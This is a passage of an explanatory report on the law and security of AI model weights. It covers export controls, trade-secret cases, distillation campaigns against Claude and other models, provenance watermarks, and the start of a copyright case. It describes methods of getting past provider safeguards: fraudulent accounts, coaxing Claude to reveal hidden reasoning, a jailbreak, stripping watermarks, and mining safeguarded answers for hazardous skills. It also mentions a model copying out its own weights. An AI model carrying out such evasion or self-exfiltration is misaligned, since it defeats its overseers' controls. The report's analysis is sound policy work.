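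The licence requirement applied worldwide. BIS would review applications for 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, with a presumption of approval, and all others with a presumption of denial. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of those 18 places could also hold weights without a licence almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if they met certain security conditions. A British company that met them could therefore have kept a frontier model in its own data centre in Brazil, but BIS would probably have refused a Brazilian company a licence to hold the same weights there. The Brazilian company could still have used the model through an app or a programming interface, which the rule did not restrict.

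BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad. A new version of the foreign direct product rule treated a data centre as a kind of factory, its chips as major components and the weights as its product. If the chips fell under American export law, so did any closed model above the threshold trained on them. A developer in Abu Dhabi that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send it to a subsidiary in India, even after retraining it on other hardware.

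### The exemption for published weights

The licence requirement did not apply to weights that anyone could download. American export rules generally do not cover published information, and in January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. A developer could train published weights further with up to 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and in some cases more, without the resulting model losing the exemption.

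A second exemption covered closed models weaker than the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert such a model when a better one was free. BIS would take the most capable published model, estimate how many operations an efficient developer would need to match it, and exempt any closed model trained with fewer. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would need no licence. A strong release by Meta or DeepSeek could therefore have raised the threshold and exempted many American closed models.

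4E091 covered only closed models that were ahead of open ones. If open models kept catching up within a year, most of the covered models would have needed a licence for no more than about a year.

Under the exemptions, a developer needed permission to send its weights to one bank in São Paulo but not to publish them for the whole world. BIS could defend this in early 2025, when the best open models were clearly weaker than the best closed ones, and it promised to keep monitoring the risks. But the companies that made the most dangerous weights still decided whether to make them public.

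### Non-enforcement and removal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped it two days earlier. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule until it was formally rescinded. The entry for model weights remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips deleted it, as Morrison Foerster note. In that rule, BIS states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

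There is therefore no record of how the licence would have worked or how BIS would have detected violations. Customs officers can inspect a crate of servers, but they do not see file transfers. Unpublished weights still seem to fall under the general end-use rules, and a company that sent them to Huawei would probably need a licence because Huawei is on the Entity List.

Even a well-enforced licence requirement would have done little to stop theft directly, because thieves do not apply for licences. The security conditions would have helped somewhat, but they covered only weights that companies stored abroad under the exception or a licence, and most frontier weights are stored in the United States.

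### When taking weights is misappropriation

The main American civil law on stolen weights is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The weights of a closed model fit this description well if the developer takes such steps.

The Act defines two kinds of misappropriation. One is acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery, hacking or breaking a promise of confidentiality. The other is disclosing or using the secret without consent. The definition covers the thief and anyone who, when using the secret, knew or had reason to know that it came from a thief or from someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. It is lawful to discover the secret independently or by reverse engineering.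 The reverse engineering exception matters when a rival copies a model's abilities from its answers.

Suppose an engineer copies a model's weights and sells them to a start-up, which retrains the model and supplies it to a hospital. The engineer has misappropriated a trade secret. The start-up has too if it had reason to suspect where the weights came from, and retraining them is a further use of the secret. The hospital has done nothing wrong so long as it has no reason to know the weights were stolen. Once the owner sends it good evidence of the theft, it has reason to know, and continuing to use the model may also be misappropriation.

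This form of taint depends on what each person knew. A court can order the hospital to stop using the model or, in exceptional circumstances, let it continue if it pays a royalty, which may be fairer to a buyer that has built its systems around the model. A court can also order the thief to pay damages, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. To stop a secret from spreading, it can in extraordinary cases order the seizure of property without warning, which might work well when the property is one laptop.

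Trade secret law offers less protection once somebody posts the weights online, because information that is generally known is no longer secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, a California appeals court held in 2004 that an injunction against republishing a DVD-decryption program was unjustified because the program had already spread widely online. Courts can still order the original thief to pay damages, and they may protect a secret that was online only briefly. But if thousands of people have downloaded a model, later users probably face little risk under trade secret law. Copyright is an uncertain substitute, because American copyright requires a human author and an algorithm sets the weights.

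In February 2023 Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta sent copyright takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In both cases the source seems to have been someone with authorised access. Both companies later published stronger models, so the leaks did little lasting damage. The legal outcome would be much the same if a model with serious offensive abilities leaked.

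### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-known American prosecution over stolen AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said that Ding took chip blueprints and other information about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models. The case did not involve weights. A rival could use the information to build a better data centre, but it would still have to buy the chips and train a model, whereas it could have started using a model the same day if it had obtained the weights.

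Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, and Google took a long time to notice. While still employed there, Ding also founded a company in China, Zhisuan. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the material into a notes app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Ding resigned in December 2023 and was arrested the following March.

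In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Economic espionage, unlike trade secret theft, requires that the thief intend the theft to benefit a foreign government or know that it will. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, found too little evidence of this and threw out the seven espionage counts, but upheld the others. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

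Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding has appealed, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

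The government then targeted the backers of Ding's business. On 19 October it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act requires sanctions on foreign persons who commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. The Chinese government objected strongly, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports.

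Sanctions of this kind could help when weights are stolen, because they can reach a foreign investor whom American courts cannot summon. But they matter only to companies that want American money, and they do not recover the stolen weights.

Civil suits have also concerned secrets other than weights. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer and then OpenAI, alleging that departing employees had taken source code and information about how xAI builds data centres. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. As of December 2025, no theft of frontier weights had been publicly confirmed, so the courts have had little chance to decide how any of these rules apply to weights.

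### RAND's security levels

Because legal remedies come only after a theft, much of the work on stolen weights concerns security. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. They also defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop.

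| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, top priority | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

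Each level builds on the one below it. The early steps are familiar, such as keeping few copies of the weights and giving few employees access to them. Higher levels require isolating the machines that hold the weights and using hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model is running. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that achieving it would probably take government help.

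One defence uses the sheer size of the file. A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the same copy takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{6}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

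or about 93 days, and someone would have a good chance of noticing. A busy service needs more bandwidth than that to send out its answers, and a thief can compress the weights, so real limits give less protection. Anthropic announced controls on outgoing traffic in May 2025 as part of a stronger security standard. The company said that the standard did not aim to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as well-resourced state programmes.

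Such limits would also slow a model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer. Trade secret law would help little in that case, because it applies to persons who take or use a secret.

### Duties to report theft

A developer that discovers a theft of its model weights has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and state law does not always require it to report the theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that definition, a developer might never have to report that a foreign agency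 had copied a frontier model and used it quietly for a year.

SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Outsiders can at least compare these descriptions with RAND's security levels.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report a theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, so New York may also end up requiring reports only when a theft causes injury.

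The gap seems hard to justify. Early notice would let the government warn likely targets or look for the stolen copy before anyone is hurt. A broader duty would still depend on the developer noticing the theft, and Ding's uploads went on for nearly a year.

### Theft and catching up

BIS based 4E091 on the view that preventing the first unauthorised copy matters more than anything that comes after it. A terrorist group that obtained the weights of an advanced model could keep its full abilities permanently, and one diversion could lead to copies worldwide. Running a stolen model is much easier than training one. The trillion-weight model above takes up one terabyte, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold it and two ordinary servers of eight chips each could run it. Controls that limit a customer to several hundred chips would therefore not prevent that customer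 from running it.

The usual objection to controlling model weights is that rivals will develop equivalent models anyway. BIS largely conceded this for older models when it wrote that controls on anything behind the frontier would be ineffective. If open-weight developers match a closed model ten months after its release, a thief who steals it on the first day gets its capabilities ten months early. So far, publication and independent research have almost certainly spread more capability than theft has.

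But ten months can matter a great deal. If a new model is unusually good at finding security flaws, its developer can let software companies use it first and fix what it finds. A theft in the first week gives attackers the same tool before those repairs are finished. A state that can steal every new model also stays at the frontier while paying only for its hackers, and a leading developer that slows down for safety testing gains no lead over that state. In Gan's model, better security would be one way to slow diffusion.

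The case for putting prevention first is therefore strong for weights that nobody else can match, including those of unreleased models, but weak for a year-old model. It also supports better security more than it supports export licences. Neither security nor export licences address misuse by customers of the developer's own service.

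## Distillation: training a model on another model's answers

A rival that wants a closed model's abilities can ask the model a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, without stealing the weights. Since early 2026, American companies and the US government have accused Chinese developers of doing this through tens of thousands of fake accounts. The technique is lawful and very common, so the dispute is mostly about how those developers got the answers.

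### From probabilities to collected answers

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In the form of distillation that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities. For each token, training reduces

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

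where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the teacher gives to token *i* and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the student's. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A teacher might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 7 percent and Melbourne 3 percent. Ordinary text would teach the student only that the next word is Canberra. The teacher's probabilities also show it that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Melbourne, and because every token carries this extra information, the student needs fewer examples.

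Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text. The token the teacher chose then gets probability 1 and all others get 0, so the formula reduces to −log *q* for the chosen token. Developers use the same formula to train on any other text, so the training program processes a file of answers from Anthropic's Claude exactly as it would a file of newspaper articles.

The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, or chain of thought, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. A teacher can also act as a judge by grading several answers from the student. Training then rewards the better ones, so the student may never train on an answer that the teacher wrote.

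Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and they also distil each other's. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, recounts Elon Musk's testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks a ban could not be enforced, because anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data.

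### How a breach of terms becomes a defect of origin

The large American providers forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model, which is a rule about use. Suppose two firms each buy 100,000 answers to programming questions. One uses them to repair its own software, and the other uses them to train a coding model that it will sell. Only the second firm has broken its contract, even if the two sets of answers are identical. But anyone who objects to the resulting coding model has to object to where its training data came from, so breaking a rule about how one model is used creates a problem with the origin of another.

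A ban on distillation in a provider's terms of service is an unusual provenance rule because a private company writes it. The provider can make the same student model lawful by giving permission, or widen the ban by changing its terms. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those users may have accepted Anthropic's terms, but SenseTime did not need to accept them to buy the transcripts.

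### The allegations against Chinese developers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax got round this through services that resell access, and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

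Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and data attached to some of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

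Other providers made similar complaints around the same time. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini and a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of disguising its access.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" (quoted in Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). The campaign alleged in June involved 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, or about 27 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily match that rate, so a provider has to spot links between accounts to notice such a campaign.

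Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised the numbers considerably and named more companies.

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
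| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Alibaba's system added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the transcripts to help train three versions of its Qwen models. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

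Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. It also kept at least some of those exchanges for training. One customer, who Anthropic thinks probably had links to the Chinese military, unknowingly sent the American company surveillance footage of someone the customer was tracking.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called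 distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

The Chinese government has responded to these accusations more readily than the companies have. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The day after the September advisory, China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law and described distillation as a neutral and widely used technique. When TechInformed covered the February allegations, it found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly.

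### The claim about Kimi K3

The most specific accusation about a finished model came on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot describes K3 as an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that comes close to the best closed models but trails them. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this. Moonshot did not reply to a request for comment before the article appeared.

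Anthropic's September report supports part of the accusation. It describes a large distillation operation at Moonshot, but most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Anthropic's Opus models, and its account of Moonshot does not mention K3. Fable was also new in July, so it probably influenced only the last stages of K3's training, unless Moonshot had access to it much earlier.

Outsiders must also take much of the wider evidence on trust, because the accusing companies hold the logs. These logs can show convincingly that somebody at Alibaba collected millions of answers, but not how much those answers improved Qwen. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours a strong American response, accepts that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one company's work.

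### Is it theft?

Sokhansanj argues that distillation usually isn't theft under current law, though American politicians often call it that. The distiller never obtains the weights or the source code, so it copies nothing in the model that copyright could protect. A copyright claim over the answers is also weak, because an AI system cannot be an author and the provider did not write them. A patent claim is no stronger, because a student model can learn from a teacher model's answers without using any patented method.

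Trade secret law protects stolen weights reasonably well until someone publishes them. It is harder to apply to distillation because it requires a secret, and anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. The best counterargument is that millions of answers together reveal something no normal customer could learn. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed against a company that had collected insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. Sokhansanj regards that case as the outer limit of the argument, because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code.

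In July, Sokhansanj conceded that the case would be different if distillers obtained full, non-public reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had done so. Claude normally returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets Anthropic's systems look up the hidden reasoning later. Anthropic said the two companies saved these signatures, opened new sessions and induced Claude to turn them back into the full text. If a court accepted this account, a trade secret claim would look much stronger, because Anthropic had tried to hide the reasoning and the distillers had got round its measures. The defendants could still argue that they had reverse engineered a product on public sale.

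Sokhansanj prefers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. A breach of terms is not usually enough to violate this Act either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, a company that opens an account in its own name and trains a model on the answers has probably broken a contract but not the Act.

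The legal position changes once the provider bans the company. A banned developer that returns under a false name, or uses a stolen access key, has bypassed a barrier. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to get protected records. The Act would be much harder to apply to a company like SenseTime, which bought transcripts and may never have accessed Anthropic's computers to get them.

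This approach leaves ordinary distillation alone. It also avoids giving AI companies a new property right in their models' answers, which would fit poorly with their own training on other people's work. Its main weakness is that American prosecutors can seldom bring engineers in Beijing to court.

### Memorandum NSTM-4 and H.R. 8283

In NSTM-4, a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026, Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He called legitimate distillation a vital part of the AI industry. The government promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The memorandum forbids nothing and sets no penalties. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adds in *AI Distillation Attacks*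 that the memorandum does not address the link between distillation and chips, including rented ones, which distillers need to make use of the answers they collect.

Congress has considered going further. The main proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The distiller must also have done at least one of the following:

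- circumvented access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- used fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- breached terms that specifically forbid using the answers to train another model.

The government could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, pattern and timing, their focus on particular abilities, or the use of coordinated accounts. Training that complies with the provider's terms does not count.

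The third condition makes breach of a private contract grounds for federal sanctions, even if the company used its real name and paid for access. The bill covers only foreign persons and only models that Americans own. A start-up in Paris that trained a small model on GPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms could therefore face sanctions, while a start-up in Texas that did the same would face at most a lawsuit.

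Under the bill, the government would have 180 days to assess who has carried out extraction attacks and who has supplied the fraudulent accounts. It would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would have to vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with them. The voting requirement covers only attacks that happen after the assessment is complete, so it would not apply to the campaigns in the table above unless they continued. The president could impose sanctions for earlier attacks too.

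Any consequences under the bill fall on the company that developed the student model, since the bill does not require the company to delete the weights or make it unlawful for others to run them. IAPS proposed adding a ban on federal agencies using models from such companies.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, after amending it to move most of the work from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In June, Huizenga proposed attaching it to a larger bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Congress had not enacted the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

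A milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models.

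### The case for sanctions

Just Security argues for sanctions because a distiller gains a lot and, at present, usually suffers nothing worse than losing some accounts, which it replaces with new ones. Providers cannot increase that penalty much by themselves. The article also favours leaving sanctions to the president's discretion, because a company has a reason to stop if the government can withdraw the threat. Even a temporary reduction in distillation might help. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the October bill, says that each month of delay for China gives another month to build safeguards.

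How much a company fears sanctions depends on the kind. SenseTime and Zhipu were both on the Entity List, for other reasons, long before Anthropic accused them of distilling Claude. The list already restricted their purchases of American goods, so they had little more to lose from being listed again. Freezing assets and banning transactions would hurt more, at least for a company like Alibaba with large businesses abroad. These measures would also create problems for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, as Just Security acknowledges.

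Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but would remove breach of terms from the definition, because terms vary between providers, change often and forbid some harmless conduct. Maldonado would penalise intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would require the government to publish a summary of the evidence before listing anyone. Fedasiuk likewise wants sanctions for industrial-scale fraud, not for distillation itself. Every large campaign that Anthropic has described involved false accounts or resellers, so a narrower definition would still cover them, though it might not cover companies that only buy transcripts.

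IAPS would instead have Congress declare that extraction counts as trade secret theft, which would help the government impose sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Sokhansanj warns that private parties could use such a definition to sue ordinary competitors. Narrow sanctions for access fraud seem better because they target conduct that is already hard to defend and do not require Congress to decide who owns a model's answers.

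### Testing whether one model descends from another

Almost all the public evidence comes from logs on the teacher model's side. A second kind of test examines the student model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to have such a test in mind on 21 July when he said, according to Fedasiuk, that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. It is unclear whether he meant a deliberate statistical mark or just telltale habits of style.

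Style is easier to check. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), trained classifiers to recognise which family of models had written a text, and reported a false-positive rate of 0.04 percent. When given texts from DeepSeek's R1, which was not in their training data, the classifiers assigned 74 percent of them to OpenAI. The false-positive rate measures how often the classifiers mislabel texts from known families, not how often a model that writes like ChatGPT has been distilled from it. The web contains many of ChatGPT's answers, so a developer that collects web pages will pick up some of the style without sending OpenAI a request.

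Another method compares two models directly. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena gave pairs of models the same prompts and checked whether they agreed on the next token more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the related pairs, and 90 to 95 percent of the pairs it flagged were related. But in those related pairs, one model had started from the other's weights. A model that has only learned from another's answers resembles it less, so the error rates for distillation are probably higher. Even 5 percent would be a high share of false accusations for a public list of attackers.

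Watermarks give much stronger evidence. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the teacher slightly favours the "green" half. Readers notice nothing, but a student that trains on enough of this text picks up a faint preference for green tokens. If the student chooses green 51 percent of the time instead of 50, then over *n* tokens the result lies

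$$z = \frac{0.51n - 0.50n}{0.5\sqrt{n}} = 0.02\sqrt{n}$$

standard deviations from chance. At about 46,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, the odds of an unrelated model scoring so high fall below 1 in 100,000. Sander and colleagues, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), reached that level of confidence with open-weight students even when only 5 percent of the training text carried the watermark.

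A watermark can reveal distillation only if the teacher's answers were marked before the distiller collected them, and many providers have not said that they mark theirs. A careful distiller can also remove the watermark. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan and colleagues removed inherited watermarks by selectively rewording the training text or by cancelling the watermark's preference for certain words when the student runs. The second method kept the benefit of distillation. Watermarks are therefore likely to catch careless distillers and those who don't expect a test.

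Moonshot's forwarding could also mislead investigators. A test of "Kimi" through Moonshot's own service might have found Claude's fingerprint simply because Claude was writing the answers, so reliable tests have to use the published weights.

### What distillation adds

Early experiments suggested that the gains from distillation were mostly superficial. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. These models copied ChatGPT's confident style well enough to impress human raters, but they improved little on tasks the answers did not cover.

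Training on another model's reasoning can raise a model's scores in mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Gemini model. This raised its score on a hard mathematics contest from about 27 to 50 percent, and a further technique raised it to 57. DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025) compared this kind of training directly with trial and error. A Qwen model of the same size scored 73 percent on that contest after training on R1's answers, but 47 percent after learning by trial and error without them.

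Both experiments started from an already pre-trained model, and distillation through fake accounts does not replace pre-training. Even 100 billion tokens of answers would be less than 1 percent of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1. Fedasiuk also points out that DeepSeek R1 was efficient mainly because of a change in reinforcement learning, and expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

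Sokhansanj goes further and infers from the February figures that distillation may matter little, because DeepSeek had only 150,000 exchanges with Claude and still made some of the best models in China. The experiment with 1,000 questions weakens that argument, because a modest number of well-chosen answers can improve a model a lot. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic later counted in two weeks weaken it further. Still, nobody has published the obvious test, which is to train one of these Chinese models with and without the disputed answers. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of the companies' strategy goes beyond the public evidence, though a company is unlikely to keep replacing thousands of banned accounts if distillation has no value.

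### Whether safeguards carry over

Some of a closed model's safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers. A student cannot inherit these, because they are not part of the model's answers. It could learn the teacher's trained habit of refusing from examples of refusals, but a distiller has no reason to keep those in its training data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a teacher's traits can pass to a student even through unrelated material such as lists of numbers. This worked only when both models had started from the same or closely matched weights, which is unlikely for models from rival companies.

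Anthropic says flatly that its safeguards do not transfer to models distilled from its own. The general reasoning is sound, but a distiller can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, and public data on how distilled models behave is thin. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that a version of DeepSeek R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8 percent for American models. DeepSeek has been accused of distillation, but this result does not show that distillation caused the weak safeguards. People also mean different things by safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios was worried about losing those that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

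A model trained on another model's answers can gain dangerous abilities even when the other model refuses every dangerous request. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa and colleagues asked models with strong safeguards harmless questions in fields close to hazardous chemistry, then trained open models on the answers. This closed about 40 percent of the gap between the open models' original ability at hazardous tasks and that of an unrestricted frontier model. Anthropic reports a similar effect in its own research, including for biology and cyberattacks.

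Providers' filters still make some difference. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect Fable's computer security skills but gave up because the cyber safeguards degraded the answers. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Protecting one model well may therefore only send distillers to the least guarded model of similar ability.

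## Pirated books: the Anthropic case and later copyright rulings

The American companies that object to distillation trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without asking. Authors, newspapers and record labels have sued them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) showed 138 such suits at the end of August. One of the best documented is *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic first took books from pirate sites and later bought many of the same titles, so a judge had to rule on both pirated and purchased copies of the same books.

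### Fair use

American copyright law forbids copying a book without permission, but it excuses the copying if it is a "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor strongly favors a "transformative" use, which roughly means that the copy serves a new purpose and does not stand in for the original. Google scanned millions of library books so that people could search them and see short snippets, and the courts held that this was fair. The test is mostly about use. None of the four factors covers how the copier got the book, and judges disagree about how much weight to give it.

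### How Anthropic got its books

Judge William Alsup set out the facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued on 23 June. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June, he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. A year later Anthropic took at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The company could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog".

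Anthropic later became less keen on training on pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's scanning project. Turvey sent the big publishers an email or two about licences, but let the conversations lapse and turned to distributors and retailers instead. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The purchases included every title at issue by the three authors who sued, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson.

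Anthropic put both the pirated and the scanned files into a central library that it meant to keep forever. To train a model, engineers picked a subset of the library, cleaned it, turned it into tokens and copied it many times.

### Training, scanning and the pirate library

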